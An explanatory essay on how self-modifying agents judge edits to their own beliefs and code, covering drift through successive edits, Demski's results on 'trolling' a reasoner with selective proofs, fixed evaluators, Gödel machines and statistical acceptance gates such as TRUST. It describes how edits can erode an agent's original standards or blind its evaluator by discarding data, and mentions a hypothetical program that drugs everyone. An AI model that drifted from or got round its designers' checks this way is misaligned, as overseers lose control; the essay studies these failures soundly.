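An agent judges each belief edit using its inference methods. If an edit changes those methods, the agent will judge the next edit by a different standard, even if it keeps the same rule. For example, the rule "accept an edit if it raises expected utility by your present credences" can give a different answer after an edit changes those credences. A series of edits can therefore produce drift even if no version of the agent misapplied the rule or accepted an edit it expected to be a loss.

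### Three edits to one controller

Suppose the dam controller sets its credence in a flood to the fraction of recorded nights on which the river flooded. It has records of 400 nights, 40 of them with floods, so its credence is 0.1. As before, the loss is 1 if the controller opens the gates and 20 if a flood comes while they are shut, so it opens them whenever its credence is above 0.05.

An engineer proposes three successive edits. Each drops the older half of the nights in the count, on the grounds that old nights are a poor guide to the river today, and saves computing worth 0.25 a night. Floods became rarer over those 400 nights, so each edit lowers the credence in a flood.

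| Version | Nights counted | Floods | Credence | Gates | Value by the approving self's credence | Value by the original credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self 0 | 400 | 40 | 0.10 | Open | | −1.00 |
| Self 1 | 200 | 16 | 0.08 | Open | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Self 2 | 100 | 6 | 0.06 | Open | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Self 3 | 50 | 1 | 0.02 | Shut | −0.45 | −1.25 |

The first two edits save money without changing the controller's behaviour. The third makes it keep the gates shut. Self 2 expects this to cost 20 × 0.06 = 1.2 a night in flood damage, compared with 1 for opening them. The edit also saves another 0.25, which is more than the difference, so self 2 approves it. Self 0 would expect flood damage of 2 a night, so by its credence self 3 is worse than both self 2 and a controller that had never edited itself.

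The later selves may remember that their credence used to be 0.1. This doesn't make them reconsider, because under their new rule the older nights are irrelevant.

Foresight would stop the series of edits too early. If self 1 knew that the third edit was coming and that self 2 would accept it, self 1 would refuse the second edit. By self 1's credence of 0.08, ending up as self 3 is worth −1.6 + 0.75 = −0.85, while remaining self 1 is worth −0.75. Refusing would give up a saving that self 0 also wanted. By its own credences, self 0 would do best if it could bind its successors to count at least 100 nights.

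### The pill puzzle

The essayist Scott Alexander described the same pattern in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). Gandhi would refuse a million dollars to take a pill that turned him into a murderer. But he might accept a million for a pill that made him 1 per cent less reluctant to kill, since he would still be very peaceful and could give the money to charity. He decides that five such pills would be safe. After taking them, he is slightly less peaceful when he considers the sixth, and he is comfortable with losing another 5 per cent. If he keeps reasoning this way, he eventually becomes a murderer.

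Alexander's remedy is to choose a line in advance and set a penalty for crossing it. Gandhi could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth pill. The line is arbitrary, but it lets him collect five million dollars and stop. A minimum of 100 nights would serve as such a line for the dam controller.

*Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* (2018) applies the puzzle to programs that rewrite themselves. If each version is willing to keep only 95 per cent of its predecessor's adherence to some constraint, the second version keeps 90.25 per cent of the original level, and the fourteenth less than half. A reader replied that a program would have reasons to protect its values and should have an incentive to change only its world model. But one of the essay's examples suggests this restriction may not be enough. In it, a program that promotes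 human well-being increasingly models well-being in terms of brain chemistry. Its goal is still "well-being", but its idea of what the word covers has changed, and it eventually gives everyone a pleasure-inducing drug.

Gandhi's pills change his values. Gandhi before the first pill and Gandhi after the last could agree on every fact about the world and still disagree about murder, and unless there are moral facts, no fact determines which of them is right. Self 0 and self 3 disagree about how often a river floods, which they can check by counting floods. Ten floods in the next hundred nights would be about 4,600 times as probable if the flood frequency were 0.1 as if it were 0.02.

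If self 0 was right, self 3 would correct itself. Once three of its last fifty nights had floods, its credence would be 0.06 and it would open the gates again. At one flood every ten nights, this would take 20 or 30 nights and two or three floods. But a belief that has moved far from the original may have moved towards the truth. If a new reservoir upstream has cut the flood frequency to 0.02, self 3 is right and the original controller was wasting water.

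This check depends on the later selves continuing to collect evidence about floods and interpreting it correctly. It is also of little use for claims that the agent can't test by observation, such as claims in mathematics.

### How true statements can mislead

Demski proved in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016) that an agent's credences in mathematical claims can swing widely even if it never edits its rules. A "troll" can cause these swings by showing the agent only genuine proofs but choosing which ones to show. The result applies to an agent that computes its credences with a program, respects the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not", gives no theorem a credence of zero, and updates on each theorem by Bayes's rule.

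Let x be a claim that nobody has proved or refuted. The troll can cut the odds on x by half as follows, using an argument due mainly to Garrabrant:

1. The troll finds a theorem t that the reasoner thinks at most 50 per cent likely if x is true. Such a theorem must exist. Otherwise, a program could separate every provable claim from every refutable one by checking whether the reasoner's credence, given x, was above one half. Logicians have shown that no program can do this.
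2. The troll proves "if x, then t". This is a theorem because t is.
3. The reasoner rules out the cases in which x is true and t is false. These make up at least half of its credence in x.
4. It rules out none of the cases in which x is false, because "if x, then t" is true in all of them.

Ten such proofs bring a credence of 0.5 in x below 0.001. The troll can then do the same to "not x", which can push the credence in x back up past 0.999. If x can be neither proved nor refuted, this can go on forever. Demski's main theorem concerns reasoners that update on the fact that t is provable instead of on t itself, and their credence in many claims can still be manipulated in the same way.

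People sometimes respond to a proof by doubting its assumptions. The axiom of choice, a standard assumption in set theory, implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size (the Banach–Tarski paradox). Demski notes that learning this may reasonably lower someone's confidence in the axiom.

Reflection limits only the probability that a reasoner assigns to a large rise in its own credence. For example, a reasoner with a credence of 0.001 in x assigns a probability of at most 1 in 500 to that credence ever reaching 0.5. These swings can still happen because the troll keeps choosing proofs of things the reasoner thought unlikely.

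A supplier who wanted the dam controller to install a new flood routine could raise its credence that the routine never crashes by showing it carefully selected true theorems. Demski worried more about mathematicians "trolling themselves". An agent has to decide which proofs to look for, and searching in a badly chosen order could mislead it without any supplier. An edit to that order could change which later edits the agent approves, even if the rule for updating stays the same.

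One suggestion was for the reasoner to allow for the troll's motives. Coloured balls drawn at random from a pit are better evidence about the mixture than balls picked to make a point. Demski's follow-up, *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* (2016), sketches an argument that trolling is fairly easy and that some such defences fail. A troll with too little computing power to find proofs that halve the odds can use weaker ones.

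Demski also thought at first that an agent with a non-Bayesian way of learning from proofs would want to edit itself into a Bayesian, which would make it easier to troll. He retracted that reasoning later that year in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*. An agent can expect its later credences to lead to good plans even if they differ from what its present credences imply for the same evidence. Deferring to its later credences would force the two to agree only if the agent knew exactly how it would respond to that evidence. A bounded agent usually doesn't know this, so it can trust its later self without first becoming a Bayesian that a troll can exploit.

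### A prior that resists trolling

*An Untrollable Mathematician* (Demski, 2018) explains Sam Eisenstat's discovery of a set of starting credences, or *prior*, that a troll can't keep manipulating indefinitely. The reasoner imagines that nature announces mathematical sentences one at a time. Each sentence has a fixed positive probability μ of being drawn, and nature redraws if simple logic shows that the sentence contradicts earlier ones. The reasoner's credence in a sentence x is the probability that nature will eventually announce x.

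If "if x, then t" is the seventh theorem the reasoner sees, it updates on the fact that this sentence was announced seventh, not only on its truth. It then calculates its credence in x from the probabilities of the draws still to come. As long as x remains undecided, the probability that x is announced next is at least μ(x), so the credence can't fall below μ(x). For the same reason, it can't rise above 1 − μ(not x). If μ(x) and μ(not x) are both 0.01, the credence stays between 0.01 and 0.99 whatever the troll proves.

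The credences also converge, even for sentences that nature never decides. For an undecided sentence x, consider a finite set of undecided sentences, large enough that nature would almost certainly announce x or its negation before drawing an undecided sentence from outside the set. The set contains only finitely many logical relations, so the reasoner eventually has seen all of them that it ever will. After that, new theorems hardly affect the credence in x. The final credence depends only on which theorems the reasoner eventually sees, not on their order.

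This stability has limits. The values of μ add up to 1, so fewer than a hundred sentences can have a value above 0.01. A troll can still move the credence in nearly all the other sentences across almost the whole range, as a reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, a hand-drawn version of the result, pointed out. A designer could give high values to a few important claims, but would have to choose them beforehand. The result also doesn't give a time by which credences will converge, and an agent may have to decide about an edit long before they do.

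The prior doesn't represent the troll either. After a thousand theorems that all count against x, the reasoner still expects the next one to come from the same fixed lottery. Another commenter called this way of avoiding trolls "a bit cheaty", because the reasoner resists selective evidence without noticing that anyone is selecting it. Resistance to trolls also doesn't make the credences accurate. Demski still regarded logical induction, which is also untrollable but not exactly Bayesian, as the best available account of credences in mathematics. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018) explores adding constraints to Eisenstat's prior, such as trust in the output of a particular program.

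### Whose judgement should decide

An agent's past and present selves may disagree about an edit, and limits on how far credences can swing don't determine whether the agent should accept it. In the dam case, self 0 and self 2 disagree about the third edit. The agent could follow the current self's judgement, follow the original self's, or require both to agree. It could also leave the decision to a *fixed evaluator*, a procedure that no edit may change. Suppose such an evaluator runs both versions for a hundred nights before deciding and compares the losses their choices would have caused. The test version doesn't control the gates during the trial. The table gives the value per night after the decision.

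| Standard | Third edit | If floods come on 10 nights in 100 | If floods come on 2 nights in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current self | Accept | −1.25 | +0.35 |
| Original self | Refuse | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Both must agree | Refuse | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Fixed evaluator with a representative record | Depends on the record | −0.50 | +0.35 |

An agent that judges each edit by its current beliefs can abandon a mistaken starting point. But this rule doesn't protect it from a series of edits that leads from sound beliefs to mistaken ones, because each edit can change the beliefs the agent uses to judge the next.

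Letting the original self judge later edits prevents that, but it also preserves that self's errors. If the agent keeps only its old credence of 0.1, it will refuse the third edit forever. If it keeps the old rule and applies it to new evidence, it can reach a different answer. Suppose the river now floods on only 2 nights in 100. An estimate that still counts all the old nights will fall below 0.05 after about 670 more nights, or nearly two years. But if the original controller had deleted the hypothesis that its gauge sticks, no amount of new evidence would restore it. The original self may also be unable to assess an edit that depends on ideas it never had.

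Requiring both selves to agree is at least as strict as using the original self alone. The extra strictness helps when the current self has discovered a fault that the original can't recognise. If a gauge has begun to stick, for example, the original might approve an edit that relies on it, and the current self could veto that edit. But the current self can also veto a repair. If the controller had already become self 3 before adopting this standard, self 0 would want to restore the old count and self 3 would refuse, so a mistaken self 3 would stay in charge until new floods changed its beliefs.

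A commenter on *Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* similarly argued that an agent's values may change because it has worked out how to make them consistent with one another, in which case the original value was arguably the mistake. Forbidding all changes to values may therefore prevent improvement as well as decay.

The fixed evaluator does best in the table because its record comes from the river, not from either self's credences. This advantage lasts only while its record and scoring method are sound.

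### The case for and against a fixed evaluator

If no edit can touch the evaluator, its standard can't change in the way the controller's did. The designers also need to justify only one procedure once, instead of showing that every future version of it will deserve the same trust. When Demski invited researchers to work on tiling, one respondent proposed assuming a fixed *meta-level*, a part of the system that governs how the rest learns, while the rest could still become very powerful. The respondent suggested that this might make it easier to prove, or at least argue, that the system would keep its desirable properties. Statistical Gödel machines, which accept edits based on test results, also assume a protected evaluator.

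Demski answered that designers may not know whether the learned part will leave self-modification alone. If they don't understand the algorithm it has learned, then even with the top level fixed, they can't rule out that the algorithm contains something like an agent with its own views on how the system should change.

In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski gives another reason for doubt. Suppose a system has one level of hypotheses about the world and a second level that judges which of them to trust. People can correct the first level through the second, but they can't correct the second, which is just as likely to be faulty. A third level would have the same problem. He prefers one system whose hypotheses can judge one another and themselves.

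Nobody has fully worked out how such a system should update. How much it trusts a hypothesis may depend on how much it already trusts that hypothesis. An observation would then change its credence in some hypotheses directly, and in others by changing its credence in the hypotheses used to judge them, which seems to conflict with Bayes's rule. A commenter proposed a component that reads a log of the system's thoughts, judges them and sometimes modifies itself. He acknowledged that the component might remove its own ability to make further good changes, but he thought this problem could be solved.

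Some experimental systems can edit part of the process by which they improve themselves. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hyperagents* that a fixed procedure for proposing improvements limits what a system can become, and that adding a second fixed procedure to improve the first limits it too. Their programs can therefore rewrite the code that proposes changes. In the main experiments, however, the programs couldn't change how the researchers evaluated them or how the system selected which versions to build on.

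Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, also let the evaluator change, but only at set points. Between those points, one AI evaluator stays fixed and grades the other programs. A new evaluator replaces it only if it scores higher on an *anchor*, a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. The system then discards every grade that depended on the old evaluator, because grades from different evaluators are not comparable.

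Permanently freezing the evaluator led to worse results in the tests. A panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5 per cent of papers from programs that had improved alongside their reviewer, compared with 21.8 per cent from a baseline whose reviewer never changed. The panel's judgements are not the same as scientific quality, but the panel was separate from the reviewers that had guided the search.

The anchor also limits how far the evaluator can drift. Iacob and colleagues show that if every evaluator's measured score is within η of its true score on the anchor, a replacement can be worse than its predecessor by at most 2η. If the system keeps each measured score on file, the same limit covers any number of replacements, because the score on file never falls. If it takes fresh measurements at every replacement, the errors could add up beyond that limit. In either case, the anchor takes the place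 of the fixed evaluator, so if the human decisions in it are biased, evaluators that reproduce the bias will score well.

Other edits can mislead an evaluator without altering it, by changing the information it receives. Suppose floods come on ten nights in a hundred, and storms cut the river gauge's connection on eight of those ten. To save storage, the controller adopts an edit that discards any night with a missing reading. The evaluator now has records of 92 nights, including two floods, so it calculates a flood frequency of about 0.02. It applies its old standard correctly and approves the third edit, and the controller leaves the gates shut.

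The designers could protect the gauge and the log along with the evaluator, but then the controller could not switch to a better gauge or fix a fault in how it records the river.

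## Testing an edit instead of predicting it

Even an evaluator with a sound record needs a rule for when to accept an edit. The strictest rule is to accept an edit only with a proof that it will help, and a looser one is to try the edit and undo it if the results are disappointing. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed an agent around each rule, and later researchers have developed statistical tests that are intermediate in strictness.

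### Waiting for a proof of benefit

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving method, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and its utility function. The searcher generates pairs of new code and proofs until it proves that switching now has a higher expected utility than keeping the current code. The program then runs the new code, which may replace even the proof searcher.

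A machine that leaves its code unchanged keeps searching, so the value of waiting includes any better edit it would find later. A proof that making an edit now is worth more than waiting therefore shows that the edit is the best one available, given the machine's axioms and its way of searching. The utility function also accounts for computing time, so the machine can compare making the edit now with searching for another hour.

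The Gödel machine must ignore any improvement that it can't prove useful, either because its axioms are too weak or because the proof would take too much time or memory. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of an edit's usefulness exists, humans can't do much either. This reply is weak for edits to beliefs about the world. Weather services adopt better forecasting methods because the methods have good records, without proof that they will do well next year. The Löbian obstacle may also keep the machine from proving that an edit is useful if the new code's value depends on proofs that the old code has never found.

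### Undoing edits that do not pay

In the *success-story algorithm*, by contrast, the agent edits itself first and judges the result later. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes an agent that saves a copy of whatever it is about to change. From time to time, the agent calculates its average reward per unit of time since each edit. If the average since the latest edit is no higher than the average since the previous one, it restores the saved copy and then checks the previous edit in the same way.

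Suppose the orchard program earns 1 unit of reward a night for a hundred nights. It makes an edit, earns 2 a night for the next hundred, makes another edit, and earns 1.8 a night for a hundred more. The average since the second edit is 1.8, but the average since the first is 1.9, so the program undoes the second edit. It keeps the first, because 1.9 is above the average of 1.6 over all 300 nights.

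If R(t) is the total reward up to time t, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the times of the surviving edits, then after every check

R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(t₁)]/(t − t₁) < [R(t) − R(t₂)]/(t − t₂) < …

Each surviving edit thus marks the start of a period in which the agent has earned reward faster than before. In a set of slides, Schmidhuber (2017) dates the method to 1994. He reports that on a task with two agents, two doors and two keys, self-modification alone cut the length of a trial from 300,000 steps to 5,000.

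This rule gives an early edit credit for later edits it made possible. A new way of storing weather records, for example, might help only once the program adopts a routine that reads them. But the rule can also credit an edit with rewards it did not help produce. Suppose the first edit lowers the orchard program's reward from 1 to 0.8 a night, and an unrelated edit ten nights later raises it to 1.5. After another hundred nights, the average is 1.23 overall, 1.44 since the first edit and 1.5 since the second. The rule keeps both edits, although the program would do better without the first.

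The agent also gets to test each edit only once, because it can't repeat the same nights. If the last hundred nights in the earlier example happened to have more frosts than usual, the program has undone a good edit. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm assumes edits that have survived every check so far will remain useful. They don't claim that it finds the best policy or improves at any particular speed.

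### Fresh tests and a shared error allowance

An agent can test its current version and an edited version on the same cases, so that its judgment doesn't depend on one lucky run. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses such tests in place of Schmidhuber's proofs. An *acceptance gate*, a rule that decides from test results whether to keep a proposed edit, draws a case at random, such as a night from the river's records, and scores both versions on it from 0 to 1. The difference between the scores is the result of one paired test. An edit counts as an improvement if its average score over all the cases the gate might draw is strictly higher than the current version's.

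Any test of this kind can go wrong. An agent that tried 1,000 useless edits and gave each a 5 per cent chance of passing would accept about fifty of them. Wu and colleagues therefore set a total error allowance, δ, for the agent's whole life and divide it among the attempts. One way to do so is to give the k-th attempt an allowance of

αₖ = δ/[k(k + 1)]

With δ = 0.05, the first three attempts get 0.025, 0.0083 and 0.0042. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), neighbouring terms cancel, and the allowances for an endless series of attempts add up to exactly δ. An attempt uses up its allowance even if the gate rejects the edit, so an agent that keeps retesting an edit until it passes uses up more of δ each time.

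The chance that the gate ever accepts an edit that isn't an improvement is then at most δ:

1. Take the k-th attempt, given everything that has happened before it. If the edit isn't an improvement, the test accepts it with probability at most αₖ.
2. The probability that the k-th edit isn't an improvement and the gate accepts it anyway is therefore at most αₖ.
3. The probability that this happens on at least one attempt is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …, which is δ.

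The argument holds even when the errors are dependent. One accepted edit can determine which edits the agent tries next, provided that every test draws new cases after the agent has settled on the edit. If the agent also keeps the same scoring rule and changes only through accepted edits, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true average score never falls. The small losses that cause bio-creep can't build up, because each edit has to show a gain. As with the fixed evaluator, no edit may change the gate or its count of attempts.

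The gate can check results as they come in. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets a fraction of it on the edited version in every paired test. If the edit isn't an improvement, these bets are at best fair, so the stake has at most an αₖ chance of ever reaching 1/αₖ. On the first attempt, α₁ is 1/40, so the gate can accept the edit as soon as the stake reaches 40.

### What the gate achieved in experiments

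Wu and colleagues tested the gate on a problem small enough that they knew the true value of every edit. A program estimates the areas under 36 curves by dividing each area into strips. It can use any of seven strip counts, from 8 to 64, and its score is the share of areas it estimates to within 0.001. They ran each policy 2,000 times. Each run began with 16 strips and went through 40 proposed changes.

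Every policy first screened a change with eight paired tests, except the policy that rejected every change. One policy accepted every change that did better in this screening. Two others went on to a confirmation test of up to 1,024 pairs, one with a 5 per cent allowance for each test and the other with a 5 per cent allowance shared across the whole run.

| Policy | Runs with a false acceptance | Curves right at the end | Paired tests per run |
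|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.50% | 75.82% | 320 |
| 5 per cent allowance per test | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Shared 5 per cent allowance | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |

Screening alone accepted at least one non-improving change in about three quarters of the runs, and each of those runs included a change that made the program worse. Later changes made up for most of the damage, so screening's final score was less than two points below the best. The shared allowance prevented the errors but required about nine times as many tests. Separate testing also prevented them with slightly fewer tests, so this experiment doesn't show any practical benefit from sharing the allowance. Zero errors in 2,000 runs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.19 per cent.

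When the program had to be right to within 0.0001, no policy made a false acceptance. All three policies that accepted changes finished at 60.96 per cent, compared with 33.33 per cent for rejecting everything. The confirmation tests only increased the number of pairs used, with 859 per run for separate tests and 1,021 for the shared allowance.

In another set of simulations, artificial edits could help, harm or do nothing. Under the shared allowance, 0.15 to 0.20 per cent of runs had a false acceptance, compared with 3.35 to 3.95 per cent under separate tests. But nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of edits that did nothing. It also rejected more good edits and ended with a lower score in all four settings.

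A gate can reject an edit without any evidence that the edit is harmful. In a test with a program that classifies photographs, the gate accepted a first round of retraining that raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points. It rejected a second round, in which the new and old versions performed almost equally. Out of 25,000 paired draws, the new version alone was right on 401 and the old version alone on 405. On a separate set of photographs, the rejected version scored 77.39 per cent and the old version 77.35 per cent.

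### The cost of small improvements

For a test with a fixed number of pairs, Wu and colleagues give a number that is enough to detect a true gain of μ with probability 1 − β:

n > (2/μ²) × [√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β)]²

Suppose the dam controller wants a 90 per cent chance of accepting an edit that truly raises its average score by 0.02. With a total error allowance of 0.05, it needs these numbers of paired tests:

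| Attempt | Error allowance | Paired tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 59,000 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 92,000 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 126,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.00000005 | 158,000 |

The number grows slowly as attempts increase but quickly as the gain shrinks. Halving the gain to 0.01 quadruples every figure. The formula gives a sufficient number for one test, and a more efficient test could need fewer.

At one paired test a night, the controller's first attempt would take about 162 years. It could simulate 59,000 nights much faster, but the guarantee would then cover only the simulated river. Sampling repeatedly from old records has a similar limit, since the result applies to those records and not to future nights.

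The gate also has to test what the agent will install. If that is a fixed set of credences, the agent only needs to test their forecasts on new cases. New inference machinery will keep producing credences, and one good result might be due to a lucky start, so the agent has to run the machinery from scratch many times and compare the results. Wu and colleagues make the same distinction between testing one trained program and testing the method that trained it.

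An agent that divides its allowance among an endless series of attempts may eventually stop improving. Wu and colleagues show that if the evidence from any one test can only be so strong, the gate will accept only finitely many edits, because the allowances shrink until no single test can satisfy them. To keep accepting edits, the agent must gather more evidence per attempt over time or have a justified way to reuse earlier evidence.

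### Limiting the share of harmful edits

In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) accept a weaker guarantee so that more good edits can pass. Their gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of harmful edits among those it accepts. An edit counts as harmful only if it lowers the average score by at least a chosen tolerance, ε. In their main experiments, ε was 0.10 (ten percentage points) and q, the limit on the share, was 0.30.

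TRUST treats q as a budget. Before each round, it sets an allowance α for the next test and deducts α/(R + 1) from the budget, where R is the number of edits it has accepted so far. With a budget of 0.30 spread evenly over 30 rounds, it deducts 0.01 a round, so the first test has an allowance of 0.01. After two acceptances, the same deduction gives an allowance of 0.03, so the next edit needs only a third as much evidence as the first.

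This makes sense because a harmful edit is a smaller share of a longer list. If TRUST accepts a harmful edit after R others, that edit makes up at most 1/(R + 1) of all the edits TRUST will ever accept. The chance of accepting it is at most α, so it adds at most α/(R + 1) to the expected share of harmful edits. TRUST has already deducted that amount, and its deductions never total more than q.

A language model uses the history of earlier rounds to assign larger allowances to promising edits. Poor choices can waste the budget but can't break the limit, because TRUST sets each allowance before the test results are available.

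Gao and colleagues used TRUST on AI agents that edited their own prompts, memory and working methods while the underlying language model stayed the same. They tested two models on three sets of tasks, which covered questions that require several documents, reading with arithmetic, and programming. In each of the six settings, they ran every gate five times, with 30 rounds per run. A greedy gate accepted any edit that scored higher on the validation tasks, and PACE, an earlier method, tested each edit with its own allowance. They also ran two versions of Wu and colleagues' gate. The table shows averages across the six settings.

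| Gate | Final gain (points) | Accepted edits that did not improve | Improving edits accepted | Largest drawdown (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 50.6% | 4.96 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% | 0.01 |
| Statistical Gödel machine, version B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Statistical Gödel machine, version H | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.84 | 2.78% | 14.3% | 0.05 |

TRUST and the greedy gate differed much more clearly in drawdown, the largest fall from an earlier peak during a run, than in final gain. TRUST's final gain was only about a point higher, and the greedy gate did better in two of the six settings. The greedy gate recovered from its mistakes because it also accepted half of the improvements it was offered. Wu and colleagues' method accepted only three edits across its sixty runs, which shows how severely its stronger guarantee can restrict edits when tests are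 scarce.

The agents had only 200 validation tasks and reused them in every round. Reuse can make an edit look better than it is, so TRUST raises the score an edit must beat on reused tasks. Without this correction, 23.33 per cent of accepted edits in one setting were not improvements, compared with 10 per cent at the strength used in the main experiments. Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right strength from the data, and the guarantee holds only if the correction is strong enough.

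### Whether TRUST permits gradual decline

TRUST's tolerance allows gradual decline. Its guarantee doesn't count an edit that loses nine points as harmful, so ten such edits could take an agent's score from 90 per cent to zero while the harmful share stayed at zero. The gate would seldom accept losses that large, because an edit that loses nine points is hard to distinguish from one that loses ten, but it would accept smaller losses more often.

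Suppose an edit in the first round changes nothing. Every paired test is then a tie, and each tie is evidence that the edit doesn't lose ten points. If the gate bets half its stake each time, a tie multiplies the stake by about 1.056, and the stake passes the required 100 after 86 ties. An edit that fails one task its predecessor solved and ties on the rest passes on the 99th test. An edit that loses one point on average could therefore pass with about a hundred tests, and thirty such edits would lose thirty points in total.

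No such decline occurred in the experiments. In the worst of the six settings, TRUST's drawdown averaged 0.27 points, and most of the edits it accepted were real improvements. But the experiments ran for only thirty rounds, and the agents had much room to improve. An agent near the limit of its ability would see fewer improvements and more edits that are slightly worse. Gao and colleagues subtract the tolerated losses in their formula for the final gain. Setting the tolerance to zero would rule out these losses, but their proof that TRUST will accept nearly every improvement, given enough tests, requires a positive tolerance.

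The other part of the guarantee limits only the share of harmful edits, which may be too weak when a single edit could do serious damage. With q at 0.30, three accepted edits in ten could each lose ten points or more, and one of them might lose everything. This limit suits an agent that can recover from any single edit.

### Scoring edits before running them

Tests use a lot of resources, so it would help an agent a lot to predict which edits are worth testing. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) measures how well a simple formula can do this. A coding agent proposed changes to its own scaffold, meaning the instructions and the loop that tell a language model to write a solution, run tests on it and try again. Before anyone ran a change, the formula scored it using the success rate of the version that proposed it and eight numbers derived from its text.

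To fit the formula, Darzi and colleagues ran 96 changes on 16 programming problems, four times each. They checked its predictions on changes they had left out of the fitting. The rank correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.18 to 0.34, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the formula puts every change in the right order. The measured scores were noisy because they came from only 16 problems, so the true relation may be somewhat stronger.

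Even a weak predictor can help choose among proposals. At each of 24 steps, the agent ran only the highest-scoring of eight proposals. The table gives the share of new problems that the final version solved, averaged over twelve runs. One comparison method ranked proposals only by the success rate of the version that made them. The other, the Huxley–Gödel Machine, spends the whole budget on running changes and favours versions with good results so far.

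| Model and problem set | Starting version | Success rate only | Huxley–Gödel Machine | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 84.2% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 85.3% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 23.0% | 25.7% | 28.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 60.4% | 64.0% | 65.2% |

The formula had the highest average in every row, but its lead was often small enough that it could be due to chance. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, its advantage over using success rates alone had a 95 per cent interval of 0.65 to 5.01 points. Its advantage over the Huxley–Gödel Machine had an interval of −0.87 to 4.70, which includes zero. The predictions also required labelling the 96 changes, which took 6,144 of the 8,496 or 9,280 evaluations in each run.

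These results support using predictions to choose which changes to test, but not which to keep. The correlation is 0.34 at best, so many changes ranked near the top will be poor. Both language models are well behind those of late 2026, and the formula uses only text, so a stronger model that reasoned about a change might predict its effect better. The study covers changes to a coding program, whose results a checker can grade within minutes. Edits to beliefs about rare floods would provide far fewer graded examples for training a predictor.

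### The proposed introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that an agent must be able to predict itself much more fully to keep improving without outside help. They compare such an agent to a self-reproducing machine. The mathematician John von Neumann held that only machines above a certain complexity can build machines as complex as themselves or more so. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang suggest that self-improvement has a similar threshold, which an agent crosses when it can simulate its own operation and use the result to choose its modifications.

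They prove that such programs exist. By Kleene's second recursion theorem, from the 1930s, a program can reconstruct its own source code and simulate it for a fixed number of steps. It doesn't need to contain a complete copy of itself, because it can store a description and expand it when necessary. The size of a self-description is therefore less of an obstacle than it may appear, but the program still can't produce its conclusions early, and it would have to simulate the river too.

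Because the simulation runs for a fixed number of steps, an edit can also perform perfectly within it and fail afterwards, like the policy that earns full reward for 66 steps and nothing after that. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also prove that no procedure can decide, for every possible change to a program, whether the change meets a given standard of performance. An agent may still be able to judge the particular changes it considers, and many changes are easy to judge.

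The threshold is a conjecture. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang prove that an agent needs a complete description of itself to write any chosen content into any part of its own code without outside help. But an agent can improve without being able to make every possible edit. Agents using the success-story algorithm or TRUST improved by comparing results, and neither method requires simulating the whole agent. The converse theorem, that a self-describing program can eventually turn itself into any other program, uses an evaluator that accepts everything, so it shows that bad versions are as reachable as good ones.

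The paper reviews earlier studies of language models and reports no new experiments. In those studies, the models had only partial and unreliable self-knowledge. For example, they had a limited ability to predict their own answers. When they tried to correct themselves without outside feedback, their performance often levelled off or got worse. These findings fit the conjecture, but they fit equally well with the simpler explanation that an agent needs reliable tests.

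### What tests cannot settle

A test measures an edit only on the cases it includes, and rare cases barely affect the average score. A great freeze might strike the orchard once in fifty years, or about once in 18,000 nights, so a random sample of 59,000 nights would include about three. If an edit raised the average score by 0.02 on ordinary nights but failed completely in every great freeze, those failures would lower its average by only about 0.00005, and it would pass easily. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not limit catastrophic losses.

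The program could give the great freeze more weight in the score, but it would then need far more tests. Scores have to stay between 0 and 1, so if losing every tree is a thousand times as bad as the worst ordinary night, ordinary gains have to shrink by the same factor, and 0.02 becomes 0.00002. By the formula above, the first attempt would then need about 59 billion paired tests. Testing the great freeze separately would take fewer tests, provided that the program has identified the risk and has realistic examples. It can't sample cases that nobody has imagined, and a representative record stops being representative if the climate changes.

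A test on past or simulated nights also misses how people respond to the edit. Engineers who trust the dam's new forecasts might stop visiting the site, and then nobody would notice a crack. The test can miss effects on the agent's later edits too. An edit might improve the forecasts now but lead the controller to stop recording the data it would need to find better edits later. The statistical gate compares only the present version with its proposed replacement, whereas the proof that a Gödel machine requires compares everything that would follow from accepting the edit with everything that would follow from refusing it.

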